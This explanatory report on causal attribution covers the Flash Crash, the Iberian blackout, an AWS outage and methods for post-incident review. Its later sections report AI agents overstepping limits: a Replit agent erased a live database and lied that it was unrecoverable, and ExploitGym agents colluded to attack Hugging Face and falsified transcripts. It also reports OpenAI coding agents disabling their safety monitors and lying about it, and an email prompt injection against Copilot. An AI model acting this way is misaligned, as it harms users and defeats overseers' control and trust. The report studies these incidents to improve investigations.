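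| Share of turns taken by ordinary traders | Crashes, balanced orders | Crashes, extra selling | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 22% | 0.50 to 1 |
| 50% | 53% | 68% | 0.22 to 0.69 |
| 10% | 80% | 92% | 0.13 to 0.22 |

In the simulation, extra selling made crashes more common, but a shortage of ordinary traders had a larger effect. When their share dropped from 70% to 50%, the crash rate rose from 11% to 53% without any extra selling. In the thinnest of these markets, most crashes would have happened anyway. The simulation therefore supports blaming the thin market and the large order together, but not the order alone. It cannot test Sarao's role, because its fast traders respond only to price changes and ignore orders far from the current price.

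In 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one count of spoofing, the latter concerning a day in 2014. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) says that Sarao used one spoofing program about 14 times on the day of the crash. It also says that fake orders led other people to make trades they would not otherwise have made. This is a but-for claim about individual trades, and the agreement's statement of facts does not mention the crash.

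A judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention, partly because of what prosecutors called his extraordinary cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Because Sarao pleaded guilty, no criminal trial tested whether his orders had helped cause the crash.

### What deepened the crash and what ended it

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, emphasise a broken link between markets. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, traders normally buy the E-mini and sell SPY. This arbitrage lets someone selling in one market reach buyers in another. The implied counterfactual is the same sell order in markets that stayed connected.

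The researchers had the selling firm's trading records. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the price gap between the markets cost the firm $98.6 million to $229.8 million, and calls the firm a victim of the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown to about 2:44:27. By then the E-mini had fallen about 3%, so the breakdown could explain why the fall deepened but not how it began. The breakdown may also have been a result of the fall, because rapid one-way price moves can push arbitrage traders to their risk limits. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive."

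Researchers also disagree about what ended the crash. CME Group credits its five-second trading pause, which gave traders time to enter new orders. Kirilenko and colleagues reported in 2011 that the E-mini began a rapid rise five seconds after trading resumed. But Aldrich and colleagues found that the wider market did not turn until about 15 seconds after the pause, when a misleading data feed stopped for a few seconds.

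For several minutes, that feed had mixed current SPY prices with prices that were up to 90 seconds old. Trading firms might have stopped buying because they no longer trusted the prices, or the delays might have been just a side effect of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues leave both possibilities open. To decide between them, an investigator would need to know how each firm's program used the feed, and the firms keep that private.

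### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report on 20 March 2026. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel, which included staff of the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

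The blackout was the first major one in Europe to result from a cascade of excess voltage. To control voltage, operators have to manage reactive power, which moves back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

In the half hour before the blackout, there were two episodes of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage, which at first stayed within its limits. The collapse then took less than 90 seconds:

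| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise. Large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and absorb less reactive power. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several regions disconnect (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
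| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects. |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Emergency systems cut off customers as designed, but engineers had built those systems mainly for power shortages, not excess voltage.

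ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) traces the cascade to several weaknesses:

- Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts (kV) at times, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, so there was little or no safety margin.
- Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.
- Several conventional plants did not absorb as much reactive power as they should have.
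- Operators had to connect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the capacity was in use.
- Protective equipment disconnected some plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

Small rooftop solar systems also switched off as the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of them.

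### What would have prevented the blackout

According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel also tested the effect of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in the grid's frequency, and found that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more of it. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, since solar panels provide none.

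The simulation does not rule out that running more conventional power stations would have made a difference, because they can control voltage as well as provide inertia.

ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, said of the blackout that "there is no single cause," according to Euronews (2026). Power Magazine reports that none of the factors would have caused the collapse alone. Several of them could still be but-for causes, like the lightning and the match in the wet forest, and the simulations suggest that the lack of reactive power reserves was one. The panel gave one factor particular importance, calling ineffective voltage control "the key phenomenon in the incident" in a passage quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

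The panel could not establish why some plants disconnected before the blackout, because the plants' owners said they had no fault records. It also could not put some events in order, because they happened very close together and clocks at different sites did not match closely enough. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes both admissions.

An engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* said the panel filled some of the gaps with simulations. Simulation is a reasonable way to study how the cascade worked, because the physics of the grid limits what could have happened, but it would be weaker evidence that one particular plant started it.

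### Who was responsible?

ENTSO-E states that the report does not allocate liability, which it leaves to the authorities in each country. A Spanish government committee had already started to do so in 2025. It reported that several power plants had not responded adequately when the operator told them to lower the voltage, and that some had produced reactive power, which raised it. Other plants had disconnected before the voltage crossed the permitted threshold, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

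Red Eléctrica's own report also blamed a voltage problem that led plants to disconnect. Aelec, the trade association of the large electricity companies, blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few plants that could control voltage. After the panel's report came out, an expert told Strategic Energy that Red Eléctrica had failed to anticipate the problem or correct it in time, and that the small number of thermal plants available had left the grid with minimal control of reactive power.

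These accounts disagree more about blame than about causes. The plants that were running could have absorbed more reactive power, and the operator could have had more plants running. Either change might have prevented the blackout, and each side emphasises the change the other could have made. As part of the remedy, both the government and Red Eléctrica recommend letting renewable plants and batteries control voltage, according to Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*.

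The choice between them depends on who had a duty to do what, and Spain's rules were loose. A conventional plant had to meet its reactive power target at least 75% of the time, so it could comply overall and still miss the target in the minute before the blackout. The rules set no required response time and no financial penalty for falling short. ENTSO-E adds that some plants may have had exemptions.

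A plant that broke the rules failed in its duty even if it was not a but-for cause of the blackout. The other plants' shortfalls might have been enough to cause the blackout without it, as in the dry forest example.

### One order or many factors

The crash and the blackout are more alike than the inquiries' answers suggest. In both, the trigger was small compared with the result. The sell order made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that the blackout cut off more than 30,000 MW, and the first large disconnection removed 355 MW, about 1% of that. Both systems had little spare capacity when the trouble started, and in both a feedback loop made it much worse.

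The sell program produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, so it was an obvious place to look for a cause. The voltage rise in Spain, by contrast, grew out of many small changes, some in equipment that nobody was monitoring, so it had no such starting point.

The two investigations also had different data. The CFTC could identify who made every E-mini trade, whereas ENTSO-E's panel could not always determine which plant disconnected first or why. But engineers understand a power grid well enough to simulate it with larger reserves. Market investigators could not simulate the market in the same way because they did not have the trading firms' programs. The trade records made it easier to single out one order, but investigators could not use them to work out how the afternoon would have gone without it.

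The two investigations probably differed mainly because they had different questions to answer. European rules required the blackout panel to find root causes and recommend improvements, so it looked for weaknesses that someone could fix. It recommended a narrower voltage range, automatic control of shunt reactors and checks on protective equipment, each of which addressed a factor it had listed. The CFTC–SEC report explained how the crash unfolded but made no specific policy recommendations, according to CNNMoney (2010).

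Refusing to allocate liability also gave ENTSO-E's panel less reason to single anyone out. The panel's membership may also have influenced the findings, although there is no direct evidence that it did. Members had to agree on a report about events that involved some of their employers, and a list of shared weaknesses is easier to agree on than a single culprit.

The rival accounts of the Flash Crash are the best evidence that the question matters, because they all concern the same event. Even the official report allowed more than one reading. In *Crash Cart*, a statement issued the same day as CME Group's reply, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) took the report to mean that "there was no one culprit" and also pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers. The other accounts compared the crash with what would have happened if the sale had been slower, if Sarao had placed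 no fake orders, or if the markets had stayed connected. More than one of these changes could have prevented the crash or made it smaller, so evidence for one explanation does not rule out the others.

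## Investigations of computing outages and AI agent incidents

Unlike the Flash Crash investigators, companies that run large computer systems usually have both the activity records and the programs that produced them. Their inquiries can therefore show in detail how a failure outlasts the event that started it, as the fictional shop's outage did.

### How a failure outlives its trigger

Bronson and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 and called it a metastable failure. A trigger pushes a system into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

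Suppose the shop's payment service can process 1,000 attempts a second, and customers make 400 payments a second. If an attempt waits too long in the queue, the program that sent it stops waiting and sends another. The service still processes the first attempt, although nothing will receive the answer. An overloaded service can therefore process attempts at full speed while completing almost no payments.

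| | Old limit (1 resend) | New limit (3 resends) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per second when all succeed | 400 | 400 |
| Attempts per second when all time out | 800 | 1,600 |
| Queue after the restart | Shrinks by 200 a second | Grows by 600 a second |

Under the old limit, a one-minute restart leaves up to 48,000 attempts in the queue, and the service clears them in about four minutes. Under the new limit, the queue keeps growing. Engineers would have to turn off the resending or admit fewer than 250 payments a second to end the outage, because each payment can produce four attempts and the service can handle 1,000 attempts a second. On a quiet evening with 200 payments a second, even the new limit produces at most 800 attempts a second, so the service recovers from the same restart.

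Bronson and colleagues regard the sustaining loop as the root cause of such a failure, because many different triggers can start it. Focusing on the loop makes sense for prevention, since a brief network fault could also have overloaded the shop. But the restart was still a but-for cause of the actual outage.

In 2022, Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations and found that retries helped sustain more than half of them. They also judged that at least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, were metastable.

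### Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a later outage with a similar loop. The outage began in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025, in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The programs involved were conventional automation, not AI agents.

Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address directory. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for the addresses to list. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that one can fail without stopping the others. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

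1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted the old plan because it was so out of date, and all of DynamoDB's addresses disappeared with it.

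The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

The overwriting and the deletion jointly caused the failure, though each component was following its rules. The clean-up removed the plan in use only because of the overwriting, and without the deletion, DynamoDB would have kept an outdated list of addresses instead of an empty one. AWS identifies the root cause as a "latent race condition", a flaw in the system's design that makes the result depend on the timing of events. Identifying this flaw explains more than blaming either action would.

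The missing addresses do not explain why the outage lasted so long. AWS also rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2, which took much longer to recover:

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear. |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the addresses, but EC2 still cannot start new virtual servers. |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of EC2's management system. |
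| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers start again, some without a working network connection. |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed. |
| 1:50 p.m. | Engineers finish removing the limits, and EC2 is back to normal. |

Repairing DynamoDB took 2 hours and 37 minutes, and EC2 needed another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover. EC2's management system keeps a temporary lease on each physical server and renews it through regular checks. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases that attempts to establish them timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it.

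This stage fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the system could not recover until engineers reduced its load, even though the trigger was gone. The delays in network settings that followed came mainly from a backlog, but they set off a second loop in the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. Health checks alternately failed and passed on new servers whose connections were not ready. This overloaded the checking system, which then took working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped the loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal of capacity.

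None of the disruption would have happened if the plan had not been deleted, but the feedback loops also affected how long it lasted. EC2 might have recovered soon after 2:25 a.m. if the lease system had been able to handle the surge in renewals. Because the leases expired gradually, a faster first repair might also have left few enough expired leases for the system to renew without collapsing. AWS does not report testing either possibility.

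### One command and one deleted database

Attribution was much easier after a July 2025 incident involving Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs software for users. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without permission. According to his posts, the agent then ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

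As with the deleted configuration file in the earlier example, it is reasonable to say that this command destroyed the records. An engineer could repeat the test on a copy of the database. Such a command erases data every time it runs, and nothing suggests that the records would have disappeared anyway, so the average effect and the but-for test lead to the same conclusion.

A separate action by the agent could have prolonged the loss. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, its false statement would have been a but-for cause of a permanent loss.

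Identifying the command does not explain why the agent ran it. The agent said that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may just be a plausible story. It is also unclear who was responsible, since Replit had given the agent access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, which would probably have prevented the loss too.

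### The break-in at Hugging Face

After an incident in July 2026, investigators had to trace the actions of hundreds of agents at once. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret value. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

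METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

To check how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random and had an AI model search for the action that produced each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six. METR could therefore identify the agents behind many of the important steps. One agent started the main message board on 8 July after concluding that its own task was impossible. Another posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and obtained data from one of the company's servers early the next morning. A third gained deeper access that afternoon. Over 90% of the 533 agents already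 active on the board joined the attack.

It is harder to say what would have happened without any one of these actions. Other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI had erased an older board in early July when it rebuilt the system the agents were using, and agents were communicating again within a day of testing resuming. This rough natural experiment suggests that the agents would have had some message board even if the founder of the main one had never written to it.

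The later steps have no comparable test. The credentials were exposed on the internet, so another agent might have found them, but no one can tell from the records whether or when one would have. Replaying the incident could have helped, but METR had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. Even with the model, an experimenter would have had to restore hundreds of interacting agents and the outside systems they had changed.

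### What the agents had in common

METR looked for shared motives by having an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents expressed in the busiest hour for joining the attack:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
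| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had an average of 3.7 labels each, so the counts show what the agents had in common but not which reason was decisive. The AI model also chose a main reason for each agent. For about 60% of the agents, that reason was learning about the scoring program. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

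The agents were interested in scoring because they misunderstood how it worked. Many already had the secret value but had obtained it by cheating, and they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject the value. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the value, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points to another shared condition. Before the incident, none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

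(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that agents looked for help when they were stuck. It is still an association, because agents with hard tasks may also have run for longer and had more time to find the board.

In later experiments, OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests more than 100-fold. This is evidence of an average effect of the test conditions, and it is firmer than any claim about one message. It does not prove that the ChatGPT setup would have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even at a hundredth of the original rate, a few could still have started an attack, although they would have had fewer others to work with.

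### Influence or coincidence?

Agents on the board clearly responded to one another, but it is hard to measure how much difference a message made. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that its next step against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. The message seems to have prompted this, but the agent might have decided to continue on its own, and OpenAI does not report rerunning it from that point without the message. Other agents read the board's posts about the attack and refused to take part, so the board did not affect every agent in the same way.

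Similar behaviour is weaker evidence that one agent influenced another than it would be among people, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks. In METR's history of the agents' mailboxes, one agent created a mailbox on the board on 9 July and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying came some eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. From the timing alone, the second mailbox would have looked like a copy of the first. METR could tell the difference only because it had the agents' reasoning and a record of what they had read.

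The agents misjudged their own influence. The founder of the main board apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but its own message had prompted others to join.

METR could also trace chains of instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with one particular coordinator. But many agents had already been pursuing the same projects, so the coordinator did not necessarily cause everything the nine did.

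### Gaps in the record

METR estimates that its data covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The falsifications METR found were obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice.

The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so METR estimated the times from clues such as clock readings. In a check against about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error of that size could reverse the apparent order of a cause and its effect.

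METR had so much material that it had to delegate most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents it was investigating. One of these analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had lied.

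METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It discovered the successful falsifications only after OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. Even then, METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, which ended most of the attack.

The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or assess OpenAI's safeguards, which are at issue in a lawsuit California has since filed. OpenAI's own review found that unauthorised communication and probing of computer systems both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. The rise is consistent with that explanation, but comparing otherwise identical models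 trained with and without such cooperation would be a stronger test. According to The Decoder, METR says a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

### A known action with an unknown cause

Two smaller incidents in October 2026 left OpenAI with the same question about training, even though it knew exactly what the agents had done. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the first happened on 3 October and the second was discovered on 6 October. Both agents were doing routine programming work inside the company.

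*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes an agent, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, that searched the company's Slack for employee feedback. A researcher had told it not to post there during the search. When a safety monitor later stalled, the agent first decided that this instruction did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and ordered the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording problems, but no human received an alert.

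In the second case, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of one program into another. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the work to a helper, it weakened this instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate", and it and the helper both then treated the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. When the user later asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

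The immediate effects are as clear as in the Replit case. The first agent's order stopped the alerts, and the second agent's changes removed the monitor. Zorz quotes OpenAI as saying it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) says the company has left open whether the agents followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. ABC News adds that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be a "benign" form of over-persistence.

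The agents' written reasoning is not enough to establish which explanation is correct. It records that the first agent changed its mind, but the reason an agent gives may not be the actual cause of its decision, and the second agent made a false statement about its own work. OpenAI has also seen several other cases in which agents launched new programs with monitoring turned off. These cases make a one-off accident less likely, but they would be expected under either explanation.

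OpenAI plans to resample the agents' behaviour from the same point, compare them on paired tests and examine the models' internal activity. Suppose the first agent suppresses the alerts in 40 of 100 continuations, and in only 2 of 100 when engineers delete the instruction about Slack. By the earlier formula, and treating these as exact rates, the probability that the instruction was a but-for cause of the suppression would be at least:

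(0.40 − 0.02) / 0.40 = 0.95

That would still not explain why the model applied the instruction so broadly. A paired test could replace the safety alerts with routine messages unrelated to monitoring. If the agent suppressed both equally often, excessive obedience would be the better explanation. If it suppressed mainly the safety alerts, a tendency to evade monitoring would become more likely, and engineers would have to look for its origin in the model's training.

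## What follows for post-incident review

OpenAI can plan those tests because it kept a record of what the agents did and can still run the models. Without both, its reviewers could only choose between plausible explanations. A post-incident review establishes what happened in a failure, why it happened, and what to change. The order of work matters because reviewers cannot recover expired logs.

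### A procedure in seven steps

1. State the causal question. Reviewers may want to know an action's average effect, whether it was a but-for cause, or who was responsible. A common mistake is to answer one of these questions with evidence about another, as in "nearly all restarts are harmless, so the restart did not cause the outage."

2. Fix the outcome and the comparison action. "The shop could not take payments for more than ten minutes" is a usable outcome. "Everything that went wrong that evening" is too detailed for a useful but-for test. The comparison also needs care. A report has skipped it if it criticises the restart without naming an alternative. Waiting carried a risk too, because the service sometimes crashed when the agent did not restart it.

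3. Secure the record. Reviewers should save the agent's inputs, the exact model version, the tool results, other agents' messages and the state of the system. They may later mistake a gap in this record for evidence. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on AI agents that diagnose infrastructure failures, warns that a timeout or a search of the wrong hours does not show that a symptom was absent. "There was no warning" should then read "we found no warning in the logs we have."

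4. Separate the trigger from the sustaining loop. A report has missed the loop if it gives one cause for the whole outage and recommends only ways to prevent the trigger. After Amazon's 2025 outage, such a report would have covered the deleted address plan but not the 11 hours that EC2 needed after engineers restored the addresses.

5. Test sets of actions as well as single ones. In cases like the dry forest, changing one action at a time makes both look harmless. Ten candidate actions form 45 pairs, so engineers can start with pairs that affect the same component. The temptation is to stop early. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that language models tend to settle on a plausible cause before they have searched all the evidence, and *It's time to step it up* describes the same habit in hospital review teams. The sign is a report that names one action and mentions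 no test of any other.

6. Replay or simulate, and give intervals. Engineers should rerun the original action as well as the alternative. A percentage without the number of runs behind it is a warning sign.

7. Report what remains undetermined. Some incidents never get a definitive cause, as *Diviner* acknowledges. If a report explains every event with equal confidence, its writers have probably filled some gaps with guesses. A better model is the database that Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agent Incident Registry*. It contains 487 events involving AI agents, with labels that mark missing information.

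The number of replays matters more than reviewers may expect. Suppose the outage recurs in 60% of replays with both the restart and the new retry limit in place. The 95% margin of error is:

16 replays: 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 16) = 0.24

400 replays: 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.048

With 16 replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 84%. With 400, the range is about 55% to 65%. Sixteen would be enough to show that the restart mattered, because the rate without it is only 6%, but far too few to detect an effect of ten percentage points.

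Even 400 replays are too few to show which action mattered more. The restart's but-for effect was 0.54 and the retry change's was 0.55, and engineers would need about 8,100 runs without each action to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The margin of error also covers only chance variation. If the simulator is wrong about how customers behave, more runs will narrow the margin without correcting the error.

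### The records an agent incident requires

Reviewers can save only what someone has recorded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework from researchers at Harvard and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), links the possible causes of an incident to the records that could confirm them. It has three groups of causes:

- System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. In the shop's outage, one could be a standing instruction to restart any service that runs short of memory.
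- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the available information. The agent's monitoring tool might display memory use but not the retry limit.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. It might have overlooked a notice about the new limit. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

These explanations call for different remedies, but there is often too little public information to choose between them. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need at least the email, the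 model's written reasoning and its outputs to determine which happened.

Some of these records are private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators:

| Kind of record | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
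| The system | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings such as the random seed | Training and design documents, a log of changes, secure access to the same version |
| Tools | Name, version, instructions, and what the tool let the agent do | Each request and response, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

The case for keeping inputs is particularly strong, since GPT-4o found far fewer of the decisive steps in the TraceElephant logs without them.

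The framework focuses on one agent and its tools. In a closed loop, reviewers also need records of the other agents' actions and messages and of the state the agents share, with clocks that agree closely enough to put events in order. For the shop, the shared state includes the length of the payment queue and every change to the retry limit. Some of these records may belong to another company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that the causal trail may lead outside the policyholder's systems.

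Records may also be deleted before a review begins. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. It had agreed to store nothing for some business customers. If a company discovered a harmful action six weeks later, the default period would have passed. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

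The EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which called for a "root cause analysis" and the "chain of events" as far as a company could reconstruct it. At that time the EU had not described how to carry out such an analysis, so a company could have complied by naming one root cause without testing alternatives.

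### Judging an action without its outcome

Even with complete records, reviewers know how the incident ended, which the agent did not know when it acted. Psychologists have studied two effects of this knowledge. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiment on hindsight. Participants read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others were also told which outcome had supposedly occurred, although for most of them it was a false one.

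People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57% on the same evidence. Across four events and several groups of students, telling students an outcome raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending people believed also affected which facts they thought were important. One sentence mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. People who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a reviewer who knows about the outage may think the retry change stands out in the log, even though it was one routine entry among hundreds.

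In a second experiment, Fischhoff told participants the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replication attempts, lists a successful replication of this second experiment with 890 people and two failed replications of the 1975 study, from 2024 and 2025. These mixed results leave the size of the bias in a real review uncertain.

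The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with heart pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

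The physician faced the same odds in both versions, so the rating should not have changed. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

Reviewers should therefore judge an action by what the agent could have known when it acted. The agent could not have used information that arrived later, and blaming it for not doing so gives no guidance for the next decision. In the earlier example, restarting the service led to more completed payments on average than waiting. If no information available to the agent distinguished that evening from others, restarting was the better choice, despite the outage that followed.

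"Knowable" includes facts the agent could reasonably have checked. If it could have looked up the retry limit in a second, not doing so may have been a mistake every evening, including those when nothing went wrong.

Baron and Hershey note that a bad result can still be a clue to the quality of a decision when the judge does not know what information the decision-maker had, and that results from many similar decisions can improve estimates of the odds. Complete logs make the first use less necessary for AI agents. They also let a colleague cut the log off just before the action, mix it with logs from ordinary evenings, and ask reviewers who do not know the outcome to estimate the risk of each choice. This is a better precaution than asking reviewers to ignore the outcome.

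### Root-cause analysis, CAST and blameless review

Organisations already have methods for reviewing failures, and each leads reviewers to look at different evidence. Root-cause analysis came from manufacturing and is now common in hospitals. A small team draws up a timeline, interviews those involved and asks what happened, how and why. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* defines the root cause as the element whose correction would prevent similar incidents. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, which concerns AI agents, uses the term for the first departure from a correct run. In the shop's outage, the root cause is the retry loop under the first definition but might be the change in the retry limit under the second, so a report that uses the term has to define it.

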